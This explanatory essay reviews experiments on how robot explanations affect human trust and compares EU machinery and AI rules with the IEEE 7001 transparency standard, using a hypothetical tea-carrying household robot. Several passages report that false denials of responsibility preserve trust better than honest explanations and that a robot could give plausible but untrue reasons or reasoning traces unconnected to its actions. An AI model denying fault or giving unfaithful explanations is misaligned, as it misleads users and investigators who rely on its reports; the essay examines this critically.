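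### Reasons from an evacuation robot

The robot in the smoke did not explain its directions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations would make people more willing to follow such a robot, using a computer simulation and participants recruited online. A simulated robot led each person to a meeting room by a needlessly long route, a figure of eight around some office desks. Then an alarm went off and a timer began to count down. A crowd of animated people ran to the left while the robot pointed to the right.

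The robot displayed one of four messages, each to about 60 people. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, it had displayed none.

| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

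"Because I am a robot" is an empty reason, since anyone could see that the speaker was a robot. Nayyar and colleagues took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found in the 1970s that people comply more often with a request that includes a reason, even one that adds no information. Their results don't settle whether this works for robots. The empty reason drew only three percentage points more followers than the plain request, and neither this difference nor its advantage over silence was statistically significant. The two messages with more content drew significantly more followers than silence, and the one about the exit also drew more than the plain request.

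The most persuasive message is problematic because both exits in the simulation were equally far away. The message nearly quadrupled the number of people who followed the robot without giving them any advantage. Almost as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd, even though they had all just been through the figure of eight. The experiment measures compliance, since neither exit was a better choice.

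A longer explanation did not persuade more people. In a second experiment with 116 participants, the robot either gave only the short reason about the closest exit or added that it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the building's exits and could check with its camera which ones were blocked. The longer version persuaded 39 per cent of people and the shorter one 42 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who received the longer version took about 7.5 seconds more to get out, which could matter in a fire.

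The 12 per cent who followed the silent simulated robot are hard to compare with the 26 out of 26 who followed the real one, because the online participants could see a crowd running the other way and were sitting safely at home. Nayyar and colleagues had planned to repeat their work with physical robots, but they postponed this because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They expected empty reasons to influence people more under the stress of a real evacuation.

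### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is whether the person then uses the agent, and it does not always match their trust. A nurse may trust a delivery robot but carry the medicine herself because setting up the robot takes too long. A man in a smoky corridor may follow a robot he doubts because he sees no better option.

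They name three grounds for trust: performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The table shows which ground each explanation in the bottle and evacuation experiments mainly supports.

| Explanation | Ground for trust |
|---|---|
| The planner's steps, shown as they happen | Process |
| The forces on the gripper | Process, in a form that is hard to interpret |
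| A summary of why the robot succeeded or failed | Performance and some process |
| "Emergency Guide Robot" or "because I am an emergency robot" | Purpose |
| "Because I know the closest exit" | Performance, claimed but not demonstrated |
| "Because I am a robot" | None |

Lee and See also describe how people infer one ground for trust from another. Someone who knows what a machine is for may infer that it does the job well. This could explain why volunteers trusted the robot in the staged fire, because the label on its side told them its purpose and they may have assumed it was competent. According to Lee and See, trust should fall when such an inference conflicts with what people observe, but in the smoke it apparently did not fall enough to change anyone's behaviour. The label accurately described the robot's intended purpose, so a true statement of purpose can encourage people to trust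 a machine that performs badly. However, without a comparison group that saw an unlabelled robot, we can't tell how much the label contributed.

Calibration, the match between trust and reliability, is harder to achieve than a single rating suggests. Suppose the household robot delivers 99 of every 100 empty cups without an accident, but only 80 of every 100 full ones. If the old man expects it to deliver 90 of every 100 cups, full or empty, he is about right on average, but he trusts it too much with hot tea and too little with empty cups. Lee and See would call this a lack of specificity, because his trust does not distinguish between the robot's functions. They use "resolution" to mean how much trust changes when a machine's ability changes. If an engineer fits a better gripper and the robot now delivers 98 of every 100 full cups, but the man's opinion barely changes, his trust has poor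 resolution.

The rating in the bottle experiment could not detect either problem. It asked about one ability of one robot, at one moment.

### A refusal with a reason

When a robot lets people down, explaining the purpose of what it was doing can help them forgive it. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot failed to come when called. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The rest read that it couldn't come because it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions the robot was helping someone where the player couldn't see, and it became available again after 30 seconds.

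Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

| Moment in the game | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to reduce the immediate disappointment, but trust recovered almost completely afterwards. The difference at the end was significant. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally at first and think about the reason later.

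Players also filled in a longer questionnaire before and after the game, but the results were less clear. Scores fell by 6.4 points for players who had read "I'm busy" and by 5.8 points for those who had received the reason. The researchers emphasise that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. The explanation may have affected how people felt about this robot in this game without changing the broader opinions that the questionnaire covers.

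This explanation comes closest of any in these experiments to giving a reason why a task is worth doing. It names someone who will benefit, and anyone can see why that person should come first. But the players couldn't check whether it was true. A robot stuck behind a door could have displayed the same message and presumably won back the same trust.

### Watching what people do

How much people say they trust a robot may not match how closely they watch it. Rosenthal and Carter measured both in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (2020). They asked 60 people to play the video game Snake while a small robot called Cozmo drove across a colourful map on the same table. Participants had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them also learned that the robot was "programmed to avoid the comets". The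 game could not be paused, so anyone who kept looking at the robot would press fewer keys and crash the snake more often. Playing well was therefore a sign of relying on the robot to behave.

Each person watched three runs of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot made no mistake in one run, an early mistake in another and a late mistake in the remaining one. On the first two maps, people who had received the explanation tended to press more keys and crash less often than the others. By the third map the difference had disappeared, presumably because everyone had learned how the robot behaved. This pattern was statistically significant, but the differences on individual maps were not, so the effect is probably small.

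The questionnaires did not detect the subtle effect of the explanation. People given the explanation did not rate the robot as more trustworthy, dependable or reliable. The paper's introduction states that the questionnaires also missed the robot's errors, but its detailed results contradict this. People rated the robot clearly lower on trust and reliability after a run with an obvious mistake.

This small effect is one of the more encouraging results for explanations. People who knew what the robot was supposed to do could give more attention to their own task without overlooking its mistakes. Participants in both groups reported errors quickly and accurately. Those who had the explanation also rated the robot as clearly more faulty after a mistake than after a clean run, while the others' ratings did not differ significantly. A person who knows a machine's intended goal can recognise when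 the machine has missed it. The old man, for example, would more easily notice that his robot was going wrong if he knew that it was meant to leave unfinished tea alone.

Some caution is needed because the mistakes were easy to see and had no consequences. If the robot had been carrying something fragile, participants who looked away more often might have faced consequences.

### When the explanation is wrong

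The experiments with driving models showed that stated reasons can be wrong, or have little to do with what the car does. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) examined how passengers react to wrong explanations. In the study, 232 people, mostly young adults, watched videos of a simulated self-driving car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person saw nine situations, three times each, with different spoken and written explanations. The accurate explanation might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist. In the third, both were wrong, and the car said it was merging right.

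The car drove correctly and in the same way every time. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10 and the share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control.

| What people were rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
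| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Preferred to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People noticed the errors and rated both the driving and the explanation lower. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving had not changed. But the reaction is sensible if the explanation reveals what the car has detected. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may brake correctly this time and misjudge the person's speed the next. If a separate network produces the explanation, as in one of the imaginary planners described earlier, the same reaction would be a mistake because the driving would not depend on the explanation, but passengers cannot tell which kind of car they are in.

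Errors were also unusually easy to spot in this study. Participants could see the road, most adults can recognize a pedestrian, and they watched the same scene with one correct explanation and two incorrect ones. Their satisfaction and confidence fell by roughly another half point when acting on the incorrect explanation would have caused an accident, so they seem to have thought about what the explanations meant.

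People do much worse when they have nothing to check an explanation against. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with language models in which participants could not verify the answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only the format the researchers call dual explanation made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The study did not involve robots, but robots increasingly use language models to write their explanations, and users often can't see what a robot's sensors have detected.

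It matters whether an explanation persuades or informs. Suppose a robot gives 100 recommendations. A user decides well by accepting a correct one or rejecting an incorrect one.

| Explanation | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Good decisions if the robot is right 80 times | Good decisions if it is right 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 66 | 58 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 70% | 78 | 54 |
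| Informative | 90% | 30% | 86 | 78 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance by 20 percentage points in all cases. With a reliable robot, this looks like a success because most of the extra advice people accept is correct. With an unreliable robot, it leaves people worse off than no explanation would. An experiment that used only a reliable robot would not reveal this harm. If it measured only acceptance, the persuasive explanation would even rank above the informative one, because people accept 86 of the reliable robot's 100 recommendations with the persuasive explanation and 78 with the informative one.

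False denials may preserve trust better than honest explanations. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people's trust changes after a delivery robot fails. People who highly trusted the robot had an 88 per cent chance of continuing to do so if it denied responsibility, compared with 83 per cent if it gave a short explanation and 74 per cent if it gave a long one. The denial led people to blame something else. Once trust was low, denials and short explanations did not restore it, while long explanations had a 10 per cent chance of doing so. A company that judged its robots by how many customers kept trusting them would have a reason to prefer denials, even when the robot was at fault.

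### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

Trust also depends on how a robot behaves while it talks. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested expressiveness rather than explanation. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of them, and said the same things without moving to the others.

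The men chatted with Pepper and made decisions with it, such as which object would be most useful on a desert island. Pepper argued for a different choice, and the researchers recorded how often the men changed their minds. After two sessions without errors, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices with illogical reasons.

Its influence on the men's decisions then fell by more than half. Self-reported trust dropped sharply for both versions. Among men with the expressive robot, levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, were linked to lower trust, and lower trust to less influence. The researchers did not find this pattern with the motionless robot. They interpret the hormone as a sign of vigilance and warn that mistakes can be more damaging for an expressive robot.

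The evidence that errors damage trust is stronger than the evidence about expressiveness. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not Pepper was expressive. The chain of links comes from exploratory analyses of a small, all-male group. The illogical reasons came together with interruptions and irrelevant remarks, so the experiment cannot show how much harm the reasons did by themselves.

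One of the researchers told George Mason University that trust in such teams must be "calibrated rather than simply maximized". By that standard, it was good that the men lost trust in Pepper, since it had started to give bad advice. The volunteers in the smoke had also watched a robot fail, but they kept following it. This may be because their robot had made its mistakes before the alarm, when nothing was at stake, whereas Pepper made its errors while advising the men.

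### Explanations that a user can check

A robot's actions usually affect trust more than what it says about itself. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that success quickly raises trust and failure sharply lowers it. Expressions after a failure made people feel better about the robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. When the robot's task was to gather information, trust recovered better if it offered evidence, such as a photo of the workspace or a confidence score. Participants who were pessimistic about the robot cared more about seeing it correct the mistake than about hearing an apology.

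If a designer only wants people to trust a robot more, a live display of its steps is a good choice, and a confident claim of ability may make people more willing to follow it. The display also improves understanding, as does a plain summary, though the summary leaves trust unchanged. There is less evidence about how to improve reliance, because few of these experiments gave people both good and bad advice and counted how often they told the two apart. The best results come from telling people what the robot is supposed to do, so they can recognise a mistake, and from explanations that help them judge whether an answer is right.

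This suggests that the household robot should give the old man an explanation he can check, such as "I'm taking this cup because I think it's empty." If he looks into the cup and sees tea, he knows at once that the robot has made a mistake and can stop it. He could not check "I am here to keep you safe", which would be equally reassuring from a clumsy robot. The robot could also tell him that it has spilled four of the last 20 full cups, which would help him decide whether to carry the next one himself.

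An engineer could test such explanations by making the robot mistake full cups for empty ones only on some days. A useful explanation would lead the man to stop the robot more often on those days and let it work on the others. If he let it take the cup equally often on both kinds of day, the explanation would not have helped him keep his tea, even if he rated the robot highly afterwards.

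## European and IEEE rules that robots say what they do and why

Manufacturers have largely decided for themselves whether their robots explain anything. But from 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require certain autonomous machines to communicate what they are about to do. The engineers' association IEEE also has a voluntary standard, 7001-2021, which sets out how much a robot should disclose to different people.

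### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The requirement is in section 1.1.6 of Annex III, on ergonomics. The section requires manufacturers to reduce the discomfort, fatigue and stress of machine operators, and lists seven principles for doing so. Most could apply in any factory, such as leaving enough room for the operator's body and not letting the machine set the pace of work. The last principle, point (g), covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures. It must also tell operators, in a way they can understand, its "planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)".

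The law mentions the "why" only in an example in brackets. A manufacturer could argue that a robot communicates its planned action by announcing, "I am going to take the cup." An inspector could reply that the example shows lawmakers expected both the action and the reason. No court has had to decide, because the regulation does not apply yet.

The duty concerns planned actions, so it covers the moment before the household robot takes the cup. If the old man asks afterwards why it did so, point (g) does not clearly require an answer. Several other limits affect him too:

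- The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A robot that goes on learning in his flat presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether a neural policy does if engineers trained it before sale and then fixed its weights. The kitchen robot with handwritten plans probably doesn't qualify, so the rule may exempt the machines that can explain themselves most easily.
- The robot has to communicate its plans only to operators, meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move it. The daughter is an operator when she sets its tasks, and so is her father if he gives it orders. A visitor who merely sits near the arm is not.
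- The requirement applies only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard. If current technology cannot fully meet it, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. The maker of a robot with a neural policy could point out that nobody can yet reliably read reasons from such a network.
- The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. This probably exempts a robot vacuum cleaner. Robot lawnmowers are within the regulation, according to Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian newspaper article, but only models that come onto the market from January 2027. A robot that carries hot tea around a flat is harder to classify.

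### Who checks, and against what

Every manufacturer must assess the risks of its machine and design it accordingly. According to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, an independent organisation called a notified body must always assess the design of machines on one list, which includes those in which self-evolving, machine-learning software performs a safety function. For machines on a second list, the manufacturer needs a notified body only if it has not fully applied the official technical standards. Manufacturers assess all other machines themselves.

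If the household robot used a network that kept learning to recognise people and stopped the arm when someone reached towards it, a notified body would have to assess the robot. If the network only chose which cups to take, and an ordinary pressure sensor stopped the arm, the manufacturer could do the assessment and would also judge whether the robot's explanations were comprehensible.

A manufacturer that follows one of the official standards, called harmonised standards, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. In its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission called for standards on self-evolving machinery, on communication between people and machines, and on service robots, with a first deadline of 20 January 2026. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that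 follows workplace risks, reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the regulation.

The Commission is also preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 a group of experts approved the first four chapters, which cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The parts on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished. EU-OSHA's *Guidance on the application of the essential health and safety requirements* describes older Commission advice on ergonomics, but that advice dates from 2010 and concerns the previous law. Weeks before the regulation applies, manufacturers therefore have no official example of an adequate explanation of why a robot does what it does.

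If a machine breaks the rules, national authorities can order the manufacturer to correct it, take it off the market or recall it. But they may not often notice a poor explanation. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that the authorities that enforce product rules lack resources.

### The AI Act after the changes of 2026

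The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including AI that performs certain safety functions in products. A robot with such a system would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These may cover explanations in more detail, since the AI Act's requirements partly address a lack of transparency. The July changes did not alter point (g) or the January date.

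A different part of the AI Act, Article 50(1), requires companies to make sure people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July cover humanoid robots and companion devices, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, also lists care robots and robotic pets. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes an exception for obvious cases, such as a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts.

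Robots in general still have this duty after the July changes. The new limit on the AI Act applies to systems classified as high-risk, so a language model that only chats with the old man still has to be recognisable as AI. The duty would be less clear if a high-risk system also talked to him, because Article 50 is not among the articles the amendment keeps for such systems.

The old man learns nothing about the cup from the notice. It gives him about as much reason to trust the robot as the words "because I am a robot" gave people in the simulated evacuation.

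### Manufacturers' objections

Industry groups asked for more time in a joint paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), but did not mention the duty to communicate planned actions. One of their main complaints was that nobody had settled which AI systems would need a notified body. Manufacturers choose a machine's basic architecture early, so a wrong guess can mean redesigning it. The groups also did not know what authorities would expect to find in the data logs the regulation requires. They wanted the assessment procedures for AI to start at least 24 months after the guide had settled the interpretation.

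Their other main complaint was about cybersecurity. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on connected products, applies less than 11 months after the Machinery Regulation. To avoid preparing for the two separately, they asked for the regulation's cybersecurity rules to start on the same day as the Act, 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers also faced two assessments of the AI in a machine, one under the AI Act and one under the Machinery Regulation. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimated that ending the double assessment would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year.

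Lawmakers removed the double assessment when they moved machinery out of the AI Act's main list, but they did not grant the delay for AI that the joint paper had requested. The European Commission had told its expert group in April that it foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity rules and was prioritizing the missing standards. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case the standards were late.

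Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the concession. It argues that AI now does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do, and that workers can die if it fails. It therefore calls for robust requirements and says investigators must be able to trace failures. The replacement requirements need not apply until about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation does. EUROGIP notes that the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

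The complaint about unclear terms is strong, and it also applies to point (g), which uses the same undefined phrase about self-evolving behaviour. But it is a weaker argument for postponing the duty in point (g). The law takes the state of the art into account, which gives some protection to a manufacturer that makes a serious attempt to comply, and a few worked examples in the guide would remove much of the doubt.

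### The levels in the IEEE standard

IEEE's standard provides more detail. Winfield and colleagues describe the July 2021 draft, which distinguishes five groups of people: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. To assign a level, an assessor answers yes or no to whether the robot or its documents have a certain property. The table summarises the levels for two of the groups.

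| Level | What a user gets | What an accident investigator gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A spoken or written answer to "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
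| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Software for viewing the log |

An investigator's levels build on one another. A user's do not, so a designer may provide the visual guide instead of the manual.

For the public, the first level requires that people be unlikely to mistake the robot for anything but a machine. The next level adds information about the robot's sensors and the data it stores. Certifiers first receive evidence of how the maker tested the robot, and at higher levels they may receive a simulation, the source code or details of the training data. Lawyers can learn whether the company has certified quality management, whether it assessed the ethical risks and, at higher levels, whether it kept full records of both.

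A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a manual would be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call a robot "compliant" without giving its level for each group. They recommend choosing the levels by assessing the ethical risks, with higher levels for robots that could do more harm.

### Assessing a teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues assess RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear that connects to the internet, holds conversations, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. A risk assessment found that someone might trip over it and that its batteries might overheat. A child might also become addicted to it or come to believe that it cares for her, and her parents might trust it too much. The original design kept no log, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate, so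 Winfield and colleagues assume that the makers have added one.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual that warns parents about the risks, and an online visual guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or it wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and a description of how the makers validated the bear |
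| Accident investigators | 2 | The new log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The assessment of ethical risks |

Suppose the bear crawls to the top of the stairs and someone trips over it. An investigator could find out what its sensors detected and how its legs moved, but the log would not need to show why its software chose that direction. Level 2 also does not require the bear to be able to explain why it went there if the child asks.

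In a second example, a company plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. It decides that users do not need levels 3 and 4, because the machine has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. The company has to write this reason down. A manufacturer of the old man's robot would find it much harder to justify leaving out the "why" function, because that robot makes decisions about his belongings that he can't predict.

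### One home robot under both sets of rules

For comparison, suppose the household robot counts as machinery with self-evolving behaviour and the old man counts as an operator.

| | Machinery Regulation | IEEE standard (2021 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot takes the cup | It tells him what it is about to do and, on the fuller reading, why | At level 4, he can ask what it would do in a given situation |
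| After it has taken the cup | No clear duty to answer | At level 3, he can ask why |
| A visitor is in the room | It must respond to her appropriately but need not announce its plans | It identifies itself as a machine and, at level 2, shows where its sensors are |
| After someone is scalded | Safety software must have recorded data on its decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year | At level 4, the log gives reasons for the main decisions |
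| Who checks | The manufacturer or a notified body, and later the national authorities | Whoever carries out the assessment, possibly the manufacturer |
| If the robot falls short | Authorities can order a correction or recall | It gets a lower level, with no legal penalty |

A robot that says "I'm going to take your cup to the kitchen because it's empty" would satisfy the European Union's rule on either reading. But if it said this every time and ignored all questions, it would still miss level 3 of the IEEE standard. A silent robot with a good manual could claim level 1 but would probably break the law. A high IEEE level does not prove that a robot meets the regulation, because only harmonised standards and certain official specifications create a legal presumption that it does.

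The European and IEEE rules also differ in who may see the records after an accident. Under the regulation, the decision data are used only to show a national authority that the machine met the safety requirements, and that provision gives the old man and his daughter no right to read them. The IEEE levels for investigators and lawyers are meant for people trying to establish what happened.

### Understandable or faithful?

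The Machinery Regulation requires a comprehensible explanation but does not specify that the reason given must be the real one. Other requirements would catch some falsehoods. For example, if the robot announced that it was turning left and then swung right into the man's hand, the manufacturer would have failed to prevent a hazard. A false reason for a correctly announced action is harder to catch. A separate language model could generate "because it's empty" every time, and the sentence would be just as easy to understand even if the robot had never looked inside the cup.

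IEEE's draft is stricter as written, because its definition of transparency requires honesty about causes. This requirement covers explanations to users as well as investigators, so it rules out the acceptable but untrue explanations that Sheh and Monteath would allow.

However, level 3 requires only that the robot have a "why" function that provides an explanation. An assessor could award the level after pressing the button and hearing a sensible answer. To check whether the answer gave the real reason for the robot's behavior, the assessor would need to change the supposed cause and see whether the behavior changed, as researchers did with driving models. The published levels for users do not require this check.

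Winfield and colleagues report that the people drafting the standard debated whether robots should provide explanations or only logs. An explanation is the system's interpretation of events and can introduce errors, but few people can understand a log. The drafters also worried that explanations make users overconfident.

The investigators' scale partly resolves this because it starts with raw recordings and adds reasons only at level 4. Winfield and colleagues note that recording reasons requires access to the robot's internal processes. If a robot stores beliefs and plans, its log could copy the belief that triggered each plan. If a robot writes a reasoning trace, its manufacturer might save the trace as the log's record of reasons, but those reasons may never have influenced the motors. An investigator could compare the logged reasons with the sensor readings. The readings might show that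 the cup was full, but not that the robot had ignored its contents.

### Does either rule reach the purpose?

A robot could answer a "why" question with "to clear the table", "because the cup is empty" or "so that you don't scald yourself", but only the last gives the purpose. The Machinery Regulation does not specify which kind of answer is required. Since its aim is to reduce stress on the operator, any answer that reassures the operator might be enough.

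The manufacturer does have to describe the machine's intended use in the instructions, and if ordinary people will operate it, the language must suit them. So the old man could read that the robot helps people with household tasks. Under the IEEE standard, the designers might also explain in their assessment of ethical risks why they gave spills such a large penalty in the robot's reward function.

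None of these documents would contain his daughter's reason, because the manufacturer had finished its work before she could have told the robot. Neither set of rules requires anyone to record it. The robot could meet the legal requirement and reach level 4 for users while telling her father only that it was clearing the table.

A manufacturer could go further by having the robot ask for a reason when one person sets a task that affects another. The manufacturer would then have to decide who may hear that reason. Winfield and colleagues warn that an explanation from the teddy bear might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. If a visitor asked the household robot why it kept taking the cups away, the full answer would reveal that the old man sees badly and has burned himself twice.
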